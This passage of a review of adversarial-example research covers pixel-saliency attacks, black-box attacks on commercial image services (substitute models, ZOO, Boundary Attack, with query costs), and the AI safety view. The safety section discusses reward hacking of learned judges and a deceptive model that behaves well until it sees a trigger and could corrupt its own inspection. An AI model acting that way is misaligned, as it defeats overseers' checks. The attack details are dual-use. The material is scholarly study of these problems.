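A high value means that brightening the pixel raises the network's output for the target label and lowers its outputs for the other labels. Few single pixels do both, so the attack scores them in pairs. In the paper's example, a pixel with a = 5 and b = 0.1 fails because it also slightly raises the other outputs, and one with a = −0.5 and b = −6 fails because it slightly lowers the target output. Together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, so the pair qualifies. The attack sets the best pair to full brightness, recomputes everything, and repeats until the network gives the target label or the attack reaches its limit of 14.5% of the pixels.

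Papernot and colleagues tested their attack on 30,000 MNIST digits, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other digits. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts, and the successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784. Each attempt took less than a second. A version that darkened pixels instead of brightening them succeeded only 64.7% of the time.

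They also tested whether people could read the altered digits. Online participants correctly named 95.3% of the unaltered digits and about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed, but only 71% of those with more changes. The paper concludes that people cannot perceive the perturbation, but the study asked only whether participants saw a digit and which one it was. Thirty-two pixels at full brightness are easy to notice in a picture of this size. The result supports the narrower claim that the digits remain legible, which would be enough for many attacks.

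The discussion of defences is cautious, in keeping with the security tradition. The altered digits were always less smooth than real ones, so a simple detector might catch them, but the researchers warn that this may not hold elsewhere. They reject an earlier defence, which cleans up the input with a second network, because an attacker can target the two networks as one. They also retrained their own network with 18,000 adversarial digits and attacked it again. The attack's success rate fell by 7.2%, and the average number of pixels it had to change rose by 37.5%. Some of the same researchers soon turned to attackers who cannot see the network's weights, and the group also helped produce cleverhans, a widely used software library of attacks.

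### Who discovered what

Biggio and Roli complain that papers on deep networks wrongly date the field to 2014, when Szegedy's paper appeared at a conference. They trace it to Dalvi's 2004 work on spam, and point to a dedicated workshop in 2007 and an annual meeting held for the tenth time in 2017. In their view, newcomers kept rediscovering what security researchers already knew, including attacks through substitute models and iterative attacks with projected gradients.

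The record supports them on methods. The 2013 paper contains both techniques, and the weakness of linear classifiers, central to Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 explanation, was familiar from spam filtering. Other parts of their case are weaker. Their timeline counts only formal publication, but Szegedy's paper had been circulating since December 2013, so the two discoveries were months apart. They also say that the 2013 paper contained the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear classifiers, but its digit experiment used a linear SVM, and its nonlinear targets were PDF detectors.

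Szegedy and colleagues had found something that security researchers did not predict. Their almost invisible changes often fooled networks with a different design, whereas Biggio's team had shown transfer only between classifiers of the same type trained on different data. Security researchers also had little reason to look for invisible changes, since a malicious PDF doesn't have to resemble anything. Nobody in 2013 was surprised that a spammer could beat a filter by adding twenty words, but it was new that a network could mistake a school bus for an ostrich when a person saw no difference. This raised a question about perception that had not come up in the work on spam.

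Biggio and Roli largely accept this difference in origin. They describe a parallel discovery from different premises, and add that Szegedy's team had expected the changes to be obvious. *A Survey on State-of-the-art Deep Learning Applications and Challenges* (2024) still credits Szegedy and colleagues with finding the weakness first, which is fair because it specifies deep networks for image classification.

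### What the security view asks of research

Anyone who claims that a classifier is secure has to specify the attacker. "Robust to evasion" means little by itself, whereas "misses 5% of malicious files when the attacker can add ten keywords" is a claim that somebody can test and a buyer can use. Attack papers have to specify the attacker too, and in 2018 Gilmer and colleagues challenged the small-perturbation rules by asking which real attacker they described.

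The test must also use the strongest attack that the threat model allows, designed for the system under test. Šrndić and Laskov's figure of 0.025% correctly measured an attack suited to linear classifiers, but it provided almost no information about nonlinear ones. In 2014 they used the gradient attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

Finally, a defence should not depend on the attacker's ignorance. Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, and call this standard security practice. Huang and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key becomes public. The PDF experiment shows why this matters for classifiers, since 100 labelled files were nearly as useful to the attacker as the detector itself. But Huang and colleagues also warn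 that a designer may be too pessimistic if they always assume the attacker knows the algorithm, the features and all the data, and so can reconstruct the classifier exactly. They recommend working out what a realistic attacker could learn and measuring how much each piece of information helps.

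## The safety view: systems that fail under optimisation or in the worst case

On the security view, adversarial examples matter only if an opponent wants the system to fail. Some researchers who worked on accidents thought they mattered even without an opponent, for two reasons. First, an agent trained to score well with an automated evaluator may itself search for inputs that the evaluator gets wrong. Second, some failures would be so bad that even one would be unacceptable, so good average performance is weak evidence that a system is safe to use.

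### An agent that searches for its judge's mistakes

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a board game, the designers can write the reward function themselves. Nobody can write a formula for a clean office, so the designers of a cleaning robot might train a neural network to judge how clean the office looks on camera.

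In 2016 Amodei and colleagues warned that a learned reward function could share the weakness that Szegedy's and Goodfellow's teams had found in image classifiers. They cited both teams' papers in a section on reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. If the reward function gives absurdly high scores in even one direction, an agent optimising its score may find that direction.

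Write r(x) for how good an outcome x really is, and e(x) for the judge's error. The agent then looks for

max over reachable x of [ r(x) + e(x) ]

An outcome can score highest because it is good or because the judge overrates it. Suppose the judge badly overrates one outcome in a million. An agent that tries 100 outcomes at random has a 0.01% chance of finding at least one of these. An agent that compares ten million has a better than 99.99% chance, and will choose an overrated outcome because it scores highest. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but the second agent is more likely to choose an overrated outcome because it searches more of them.

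An agent that exploits its own judge resembles someone attacking a classifier, but the agent changes the world to raise its score, while the attacker changes a picture to raise the loss. The agent also has no reason to stay within ε of an ordinary picture, so the closest early experiment was the one by Nguyen's team on fooling images. Amodei and colleagues classed that paper as security rather than safety, alongside Papernot's attack. They distinguished security from abuse, in which the adversary controls the AI system, but an agent that exploits its own judge fits neither category.

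Their proposed remedy, "counterexample resistance", included adversarial training and networks that keep track of uncertainty about their own weights. They warned that it would address only some kinds of reward hacking. For example, it would not stop a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess from closing its eyes. A reward function that detects no mess in a black image has classified the image correctly, so making it more robust would not help. They also suggested giving the reward function an agent that would look for situations the system rates highly but people rate poorly. This agent would have to be more powerful, in some sense, than the agent it checks.

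*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a DeepMind research agenda from late 2018, relied on learned models to judge an agent's behaviour. Its first assumption was that a system can learn what users intend "to a sufficiently high accuracy". If the optimiser argument is right, average accuracy is the wrong measure, because it hides the rare errors that an optimiser would find. In later experiments, agents exploited errors in learned rewards.

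The research nonprofit FAR.AI developed the argument further in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The paper distinguishes the main system, which acts in the world, from helper systems that train or check it. FAR.AI used its own judgement to rate how far the main system could exploit its helpers under different approaches to alignment.

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Overall risk |
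|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| AI systems that help people to judge | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplifying an imitator with copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that only audit the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The main system's incentive to exploit a helper is high where the helper's output is the training signal. An auditing tool doesn't provide that signal, but there is still some pressure to fool it if developers use its results to decide which training runs to abandon. FAR.AI was therefore more worried about protecting the helpers than the main system, which it thought would not necessarily be dangerous if it were well aligned but had exploitable weaknesses. A security engineer would start with the deployed system, because attackers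 can reach it.

Even systems with superhuman skill can have serious weaknesses. FAR.AI's researchers showed this with the Go program KataGo. They trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against KataGo. Go was a hard place to find such weaknesses, because beating opponents is the whole aim of a Go program. But the opponent came from outside, so the result doesn't show that an agent would find such weaknesses in the system that evaluates it. FAR.AI put the chance that researchers will solve robustness before AI transforms society at 20%, and the chance that they never will at 35%. It therefore favoured alignment methods that still work when some of their parts are vulnerable.

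Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue more generally, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, that a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, and they give formal conditions for this. They acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking are harmless and that designers can usually fix the objective. Their argument covers misspecified objectives of every kind, so it would hold even if learned judges had no adversarial examples.

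### When one failure is too many

Paul Christiano, a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", was worried about catastrophes, which he defined in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) as events so bad that we are unwilling to let them happen even once. His example was a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

Ordinary testing provides weak evidence about such events. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, considered a system that has passed n independent trials without failing and will face m more of the same kind. If every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one failure is

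m / (m + n + 1)

After a million tests without a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 50% over the next million uses and about 1% over the next 10,000. These figures assume that the system receives the same kinds of input in use as in testing.

Searching for failures can be much faster than testing at random. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) describes tests on a simulated car and humanoid. The researchers used less robust versions of the agent to learn where failures tend to occur, concentrated their tests there, and corrected for that choice when estimating the true failure rate. They found failures in minutes to hours, while random testing took days. The adversary here is a testing tool and does not represent a real attacker.

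Christiano wanted to use such a search in training. In his model, each run of the agent produces a transcript of what it observed and did, and a judge labels the transcript as catastrophic or not. The judge should label it catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible. The agent's designers can consult the judge freely during training, but once the agent is at work there is no time to ask. In principle, they could run the agent in every possible environment, train it on each catastrophe, and repeat until none remained. Since there are far too many environments for that, Christiano proposed a game against a second learning system:

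1. The agent and the adversary take turns, with the adversary playing the part of the environment.
2. If the transcript is catastrophic, the agent trains on it with a reward of −1 and the adversary with a reward of +1. The count of safe games goes back to zero.
3. If it is not catastrophic, the adversary gets −1 and they play again.
4. After a set number of safe games in a row, the agent goes on to a real task.

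The hope is that if the adversary can't produce a catastrophe, the real world can't either. A year later, Mądry's team published a method with much the same structure, except that the adversary chooses a small perturbation instead of a whole environment. Christiano saw serious problems with his method and did not expect it to work alone.

By February 2018 he was considering adversarial training together with verification and transparency. He had also narrowed the goal to preventing "malign" failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something actively harmful, and was less concerned with honest mistakes.

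In adversarial training, the search for failures may stop too soon. Christiano imagined a case in which finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The thirtieth would then take 34 years and the fortieth about 35,000. Meanwhile, the world, which is far more complex than any training process, would keep producing new situations.

Verification means proving that no input makes the system behave badly. This is hard for large networks, and it requires a precise definition of "badly". For small perturbations the definition is easy, since the label must not change for any perturbation within ε, but nobody has a similar formula for avoiding catastrophe. One of Christiano's suggestions was to train a slow but reliable model of a human overseer and then prove that the fast system never does anything the slow model would reject.

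Transparency means looking inside the network to see under what conditions it would fail. Christiano was fairly hopeful about this for malign failures, because training can only make a part of the network intelligent if that part does something on the training data. Any machinery capable of skilled harm should therefore already be running during training, when an examiner could find it. But he warned against repeatedly training away whatever the examiner finds, since this might leave only the failures that the examiner cannot understand.

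### Relaxed adversarial training

Hubinger adapted Christiano's method to failures that no adversary can produce in advance. His hardest case is a deceptive system that behaves well in training so that it can behave differently later. It needs a signal that training is over. The signal could be as simple as the date, but a good one would be the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody had factored. The system could easily check whether an input contained the factors, but an adversary could not create such an input without factoring the number.

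The method therefore asks the adversary for a description of a situation, called a pseudo-input, instead of an actual input. Training then goes as follows:

1. The adversary describes a kind of situation, α, in which the model might behave unacceptably.
2. An overseer estimates how likely such a situation is once the model is in use.
3. The overseer examines the model and estimates how likely it is to behave unacceptably in that situation.
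4. Training penalises the model by the product of the two estimates.

penalty = P(α) × P(unacceptable behaviour, given α)

If the described factors had a one in a thousand chance of turning up, and the model had a 50% chance of misbehaving when they did, the penalty would be the product of the two, 0.0005. The adversary looks for the description that makes this penalty largest. With correct estimates, the penalty can never exceed the model's total probability of misbehaving, because it counts only the failures that fit the description.

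The third step is now the difficult one, because the overseer cannot run the model on an input that nobody can create and has to judge from the model's internals how it would behave. Hubinger concluded that the proposal depends on transparency tools that did not yet exist. The adversary and the overseer are also amplified versions of the model, for instance a person working with many copies of it. A model that is already deceptive could therefore corrupt its own inspection, so the checks have to catch the problem before the model becomes deceptive.

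The Alignment Research Center's later *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophe without finding an example of one. For instance, if a catastrophe requires 20 internal features of a network to be active together, and each is independently active one time in a hundred, its probability is 10⁻⁴⁰. Billions of random samples would almost certainly not include one, but someone who understood the network could calculate the probability. The centre's methods had not yet beaten importance sampling, an established technique that samples rare cases more often and corrects for doing so.

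### How two laboratories classified the problem

OpenAI's 2017 post, which called adversarial examples both a security and a safety problem, made a looser case for safety than either of the arguments above. OpenAI described the central question in AI safety as how to make agents that are much more intelligent than people behave as their designers intend, and argued that adversarial examples show that even simple algorithms already behave in unintended ways. In one example, a change too subtle for a person to see made an agent playing the video game Pong move its paddle down when it should have gone up. The post treated this as a small, existing case of a larger problem, but did not explain how a misread picture would lead to a dangerous agent.

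DeepMind's researchers drew more formal distinctions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small simulated worlds in which the agent sees a reward while a hidden score measures what the designers want. The paper classes a problem as one of specification if the reward and the hidden score differ, and as one of robustness if they agree but the agent still does badly. It lists adversaries among the robustness problems. In September 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) announced a scheme by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini that divides technical safety into specification (saying what the system should do), robustness (keeping it safe under disturbance) and a third category, assurance (monitoring and controlling it in use).

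Adversarial examples can cause failures of either robustness or specification, depending on which part of the system makes the mistake. If a robot's camera misreads a stain as clean floor but its reward is correct, the failure is one of robustness. It becomes a specification failure if the network that computes the reward makes the same mistake, because the reward then no longer matches what the designers want.

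### Birds and bicycles

Also in September 2018, researchers at Google and OpenAI proposed a contest that dropped the limit on perturbations. The organisers included Goodfellow and Carlini, who had worked on attacks, as well as Christiano. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) called for classifiers that never make a confident mistake, and argued that this would protect against accidents as well as attacks. One example was a home assistant that mishears a name and sends a private message to the wrong person. An assistant that could detect its own uncertainty could ask the user to confirm the name first.

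The task was to tell birds from bicycles. Attackers would have full access to each model and could submit any picture, including a new photograph, a composite or a computer rendering. An attack would succeed if every human judge agreed on what the picture showed and the model confidently gave the other answer. A model could abstain on anything an attacker sent, but it had to label 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

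*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) announced a contest that would open once entrants had beaten three fixed attacks in a warm-up. One attack rotated and shifted the pictures, and the other two searched for small pixel changes. The table gives the accuracy of three entries when each model classified 80% of the pictures.

| Entry | Date | Rotations and shifts | Pixel search, ℓ∞ | Pixel search, ℓ2 |
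|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's baseline network, trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2 | January 2019 | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR adversarial training | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The perfect score is weak evidence of how the entry would perform against unrestricted attacks. Brown and colleagues had predicted that some entries would be tailored to the fixed attacks and fail against others, so they planned a second stage. The organisers still write in the contest's code repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, that they are checking the winning entry and preparing to launch the full contest.

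### Objections

Inputs that cause catastrophes are unlikely to differ from ordinary photographs by only a few brightness levels per pixel, so a critic could accept both safety arguments and still see little value in most research on adversarial examples. Christiano's adversary controls a whole environment, and the contest allowed any picture, so neither proposal depends on small perturbations. Brown and colleagues pointed out that resisting small pixel changes does not protect a model against small rotations. The best defence of studying small perturbations is that they provide an easy first test, in which everyone agrees on the right answer. A method that fails this test is unlikely to succeed against a wider search. Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because a wider search may find other kinds of failure.

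A second objection is that nobody can list all the ways a system might fail. DeepMind (2022) made this point about language models, citing Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into sending racist messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but missed this one, and it withdrew Tay within 16 hours. At Redwood Research, a nonprofit, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried adversarial training on a narrow version of the problem, training a system to continue stories without anyone getting injured. FAR.AI notes that the system was still exploitable after extensive adversarial training. Filan (2022), in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, discusses the project as work on minimising catastrophes, one of two parts of alignment, alongside overseeing systems that people find hard to judge.

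Supporters reply that they don't need a complete list of failures. Each of Hubinger's descriptions can cover a huge number of inputs, and the Alignment Research Center hopes to do without examples altogether. Christiano also narrows the task by focusing on malign failures, so a system could make many ordinary mistakes and still meet his standard. Nobody has yet made these methods work on a powerful system.

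The hardest objection is that a judge may be unable to tell what counts as a failure. People can agree on whether a picture shows a bird, and the contest's organisers discarded any picture that people disagreed about. But a powerful system might take a catastrophic action that looks harmless to a human judge. A commenter on "Learning with catastrophes" also pointed out that if the judge looks only at outcomes, some environments will produce a catastrophe whatever the agent does, and no training can prevent it. Christiano's definition partly answers this by requiring a bad decision as well as a bad outcome, but the judge then has to recognise bad decisions. He proposed that the judge be a team of people and AI systems that together are more competent than the system in training. But that team would include learned judges, and training would reward the system for exploiting their mistakes.

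## Can an outsider attack a model without seeing inside it?

Companies that sell image recognition usually keep their networks' weights secret. Between 2013 and 2018, researchers developed two ways to attack such a network anyway. An attacker can rely on transferability, the tendency of inputs that fool one network to fool others, or can send the target many inputs and work out from its answers which changes bring it closer to a mistake.

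### Networks trained on different pictures

Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer in their 2013 paper. They trained two networks of different designs on half of the 60,000 MNIST training digits, and a third network, with the same design as the first, on the other half. They then made adversarial versions of the test digits for the first network and tested the other two on them. The table gives the share that each network got wrong, and the size of the changes to the images as a root-mean-square on a 0-to-1 scale.

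| Test digits shown | Different design, same half | Same design, other half |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest adversarial change (about 0.06) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same change enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The networks misread about 2% of unaltered digits, so an error rate of 5.9% is a weak effect. The enlarged changes are much more convincing. Across all pairs of networks trained on different halves of the training data, the error rate ranged from 22% to 50% for the enlarged changes, compared with 5.1% to 8.2% for the smallest ones. The smallest change that fools one network moves the digit barely across that network's boundary between two labels, and another network's boundary may lie in a slightly different place. A larger change in the same direction is more likely to cross both boundaries.

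The two halves had no pictures in common, so the shared mistakes could not have come from quirks of particular training pictures. But both halves came from the same collection, and an attacker may not have data so similar to the target's.

### Copying a model from its answers

Biggio's team had trained a substitute on 100 files of the kind the target had learned from. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) assumed an attacker with even less, who had no large collection of data and saw only the target's label for each input, without a confidence score.

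1. The attacker collects a few pictures of the right general kind, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit, and picks a network design that suits the task.
2. The attacker sends the pictures to the target and records its labels.
3. The attacker trains the substitute on these labelled pictures.
4. For each picture x, the attacker adds a new one, x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F_y(x)). Here y is the target's label for x, F_y is the substitute's output for that label, and λ is a step of about a tenth of the brightness range. This doubles the collection.
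5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4, typically six times.
6. The attacker runs FGSM on the substitute and sends the results to the target.

Step 4, the gradient step, is the new idea. Querying the target on every possible picture would give a perfect copy, but nobody could make that many queries, and substitutes trained on random noise failed to learn. The gradient step chooses queries in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, because the target's answers there are the most useful for training it.

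The first target was MetaMind, an online service that trained networks for its customers. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, waited 36 hours, and got access to a network that was 94.97% accurate, with no information about its design. They started the attack with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. After six rounds they had 6,400 pictures and a substitute network that recognised only 67% of the MNIST test digits. MetaMind's network still misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made for the substitute, with ε at 0.3. When they started with 150 real MNIST test digits instead, it misclassified 84.24%.

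They repeated the attack, with either a neural network or logistic regression as the substitute, on models that Amazon and Google had trained for them.

| Queries | Amazon, network substitute | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, network substitute | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
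| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The first refinement was to reverse the direction of the step every few rounds. The second was to extend only 400 randomly chosen pictures at a time after the third round. Without a limit like this, the number of queries doubles each round and soon becomes expensive or easy to notice.

These were commercial services, but the researchers had used them to train their own models on a public set of digits, and Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was plain logistic regression. Changes to an image are also easy to see at an ε of 0.3. The size of the changes alone does not explain the results, since random noise of about that strength had made the models of Szegedy's team misread between 3% and 23% of digits. At the same ε, the attack succeeded between 64% and 69% of the time against a network that the researchers themselves had trained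 to recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign.

The paper seems to overstate its conclusion that the design of the substitute matters little. In a trial of nine designs, with ε at 0.4, the success rate ranged from 43% to 76%. The best design was an exact copy of the target's, and removing the convolutional layers, which detect the same local pattern anywhere in a picture, lowered the success rate the most. Hiding the target's own gradients (gradient masking) does not stop the attack, because the attacker uses the substitute's gradients.

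### Transfer between different kinds of model

Amazon's logistic regression was a hint that the substitute and the target could be different kinds of model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) tested this on MNIST with five kinds: neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees (which sort inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests) and nearest-neighbour classifiers (which copy the labels of the most similar training digits).

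They first trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits. More than 94% of adversarial examples transferred between any two logistic regressions, and at least 49% transferred between any two neural networks. Transfer rates were lower within the other three kinds.

The researchers then tested whether examples made for one kind of model would fool other kinds. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples made for logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The neural network was the hardest to fool, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on which model the examples were made for. A vote among all five models was still wrong on 44.14% of the examples made for logistic regression. Some of the low error rates mean little, because the attack on decision trees made changes about a tenth as large as those of the other attacks,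 and the researchers could not adjust it to match.

Adversarial examples can even transfer between models that perform different tasks. Wiyatno and colleagues give the example of a model that labels the regions of a picture and one that detects the objects in it.

### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) moved the study of transfer from MNIST, which has ten labels and very simple pictures, to ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. It also distinguished untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong label, from targeted attacks, which succeed only if the model gives the label the attacker chose. Earlier work on transfer had mostly not separated the two.

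The study used five well-known networks (three versions of ResNet, plus VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. Untargeted examples, which were meant to cause any wrong label, fooled networks other than the one they were made for between 61% and 95% of the time. Targeted examples were meant to produce a chosen label, unrelated in meaning to the correct one. They nearly always worked on the network they were made for, but another network gave the chosen label in only 0% to 4% of cases. Larger changes to the photographs did not help.

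The remedy was to attack several networks at once, on the theory that a change which works on four of them has a better chance with a fifth. With Jᵢ(x)ₜ for the probability that network i gives the chosen label t, and αᵢ for its share of the vote, the attacker solves

minimise −log( Σᵢ αᵢ Jᵢ(x + δ)ₜ ) + λ · (size of δ)

The fifth network, which the attack had not used, gave the attacker's chosen label for 38% to 46% of the pictures when it was a ResNet, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. The ResNets were probably fooled most often because the attack had used two closely related networks. Untargeted examples made the same way fooled the fifth network at least 94% of the time.

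These changes were much larger than the ones that fooled AlexNet in 2013, which averaged 1.7 brightness levels out of 255. The untargeted examples made for single networks differed from the originals by a root-mean-square average of about 23 levels, and the targeted ones made for groups of networks by about 30. Liu and colleagues could fool a single network with changes of less than 2 levels, but those examples transferred poorly.

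The researchers also tested Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, without knowing its training data, network or list of labels, and without querying it to train a substitute model. When they submitted targeted examples made to fool four networks at once, Clarifai gave 76% of them labels unrelated to the picture and 18% labels close in meaning to the target. For examples made to fool VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. Clarifai labelled a picture of rose hips, altered to be classified as "stupa", with words including "Buddha" and "temple". The researchers judged by eye which labels were close to the target, so they may have counted too many.

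### How much the models share

If Goodfellow's linear explanation of transfer is right, different models should have similar gradients. Papernot's team found support for this on MNIST, where the substitute's gradients were correlated with the target's. Liu's team found that the gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular on ImageNet, and concluded that the explanation does not hold there.

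The ImageNet networks did have similarly placed decision boundaries. Liu's team started from a photograph of an anemone fish and altered it along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random one, recording each network's label at every point. The regions where the five networks gave the right answer nearly coincided. The networks' boundaries can be similar even though their gradients differ, because a gradient describes only the slope at the photograph, and the boundary lies some distance away.

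Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how many directions two models have in common. Suppose that a step of fixed length along the gradient raises the loss by some amount, and that the attacker needs only a fraction α of that rise. How many directions, all at right angles to each other, are good enough? If the loss is roughly linear near the picture, the answer is

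k = 1/α², rounded down, or the number of pixel values if that is smaller

The formula follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The squares of the gradient's cosines with mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, and each useful direction accounts for at least α² of that total. There are therefore four such directions if half the rise is enough, and 25 if a fifth is enough.

For two simple networks trained on MNIST, an average of about 44 directions of change fooled the first network, and about 25 of those also fooled the second. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For two convolutional networks, the usual design for images, about 15 directions fooled the first and only about 2 fooled both. The changes had an ℓ2 length of up to 5, which on a 784-pixel digit is a root-mean-square change of at most about 18% of the brightness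 range.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between two networks' decision boundaries. Moving from a digit in an adversarial direction, they reached the first network's boundary after 1.64 units on average, and the second network's boundary was typically only 0.32 units away from it. A change of length 5 goes well past both. When the second network had gone through adversarial training, the gap grew to 0.63, still much too small to stop transfer. The boundaries were also close together in directions unrelated to attacks, such as the line from one digit to the nearest digit with a different label.

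The evidence for a compact shared space is weaker on harder pictures. *PubDef* (2023) describes a CIFAR-10 test in which researchers made 264 adversarial examples from the same picture and checked whether a few directions accounted for most of the variation among them. For the three pictures they plotted, they saw some sign of this among examples made for robustly trained models.

### Attacks that only ask questions

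An attacker who relies on transfer cannot tell in advance whether an example that fools a substitute model will also fool the target. An attacker who can query the target without limit does not need a substitute.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimated the target's gradient from its confidence scores. If f is the attack's loss, computed from those scores, the attacker makes pixel i very slightly brighter, then very slightly darker, and compares:

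slope for pixel i ≈ [ f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

Here h is 0.0001 and eᵢ is a change to pixel i alone. This takes two queries per pixel value. Inception-v3, a large ImageNet network, takes pictures with 268,203 values, so one full gradient would require 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. ZOO therefore updates 128 randomly chosen values at a time. For large pictures, it searches for a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and stretches it over the whole picture. On hard cases, it moves to finer patterns and concentrates on the regions that have changed most.

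On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ZOO did nearly as well as an attack with full access to the network. It produced a chosen label in 98.9% of attempts on MNIST and about 97% on CIFAR-10, compared with 26.74% and 11.48% for the best substitute attack. Even for untargeted attacks on MNIST, the substitute method succeeded only 40.6% of the time, half the rate Papernot's team had reported against MetaMind, although here the substitute and the target had the same design. The substitute method's success evidently depends a lot on the target and the settings. On ImageNet, ZOO fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of 150 pictures, taking about 20 minutes for each. At two queries per slope, one picture could require as many as 384,000 queries.

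In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues reduced the number of queries needed by testing random noise patterns over the whole picture instead of single pixels. They compared the model's score for the target label when a pattern was added to the picture with its score when the same pattern was subtracted. Averaging a few dozen patterns, each weighted by the difference between its two scores, gave a rough gradient that was good enough for PGD.

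They also considered services that reveal less. If a service returns only its top few labels with scores, an attacker who wants a photograph of skiers labelled "dog" starts from a photograph of a dog. The attack then alternates between making the picture more like the skiers and raising the score for "dog", keeping "dog" on the list throughout. If the service returns no scores, the attacker adds random noise to the picture many times and uses the share of noisy copies still labelled "dog" as a stand-in for the score.

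Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, had published a simpler attack for this last case, the Boundary Attack. It starts from a picture that the model already labels wrongly, which can be pure noise. Each move consists of a small step in a random direction that keeps the distance to the original picture the same, then a small step towards the original. The attack keeps the move if the label is still wrong. It adjusts its step size so that the label stays wrong after about half of the random steps, and it follows the boundary between right and wrong labels towards the point nearest the original.

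| Attack on an ImageNet network | What the attacker sees | Goal | Success | Queries per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | All scores | Any wrong label | 88.9% | Up to 384,000 |
| Ilyas and colleagues | All scores | Chosen label | 99.2% | 11,550 (median) |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label and its score | Chosen label | 93.6% | 49,624 (median) |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label only | Chosen label | 90% | 2.7 million (median) |
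| Brendel and colleagues | Top label only | Any wrong label, smallest change | Starts from a success | 1.2 million (average) |

A Clarifai service that detects indecent pictures allows 2,500 free queries and then charges at least $2.40 per thousand, according to Ilyas and colleagues. At that rate, their three attacks would cost about $22, $113 and $6,500 per picture. Almost anyone could afford the first, but the last would be worthwhile only for a valuable target. A service could also notice millions of nearly identical pictures, although an attacker could spread them over many accounts.

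The Boundary Attack used 1.2 million queries to find a change about as small as the best gradient attacks could find. An attacker who can accept a somewhat larger change needs far fewer queries. In one example, the attack started from a picture of a Dalmatian. After about 10,000 queries, people could plainly see a cat in the picture, but the network still classified it as a Dalmatian.

Commercial systems were harder to attack than these research networks, but some attacks succeeded. Brendel and colleagues ran the attack on Clarifai's models for recognising brands and celebrities, and in most cases needed changes one hundred to three hundred times larger, in root-mean-square terms, than those that fooled ImageNet networks. Some of the altered images had visible noise. Ilyas's team got Google's Cloud Vision service to label a picture of skiers as a dog with 91% confidence, with ε at 0.1, but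 they demonstrated this on only one picture and gave no success rate. Google had trained that model on its own data, whereas Papernot's team had attacked a model trained on digits they had uploaded themselves.

### The 2017 competition

Researchers who test their own attack on their own defence have an interest in the result. Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, therefore organised a contest for NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference, in which teams attacked each other's defences. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules and results.

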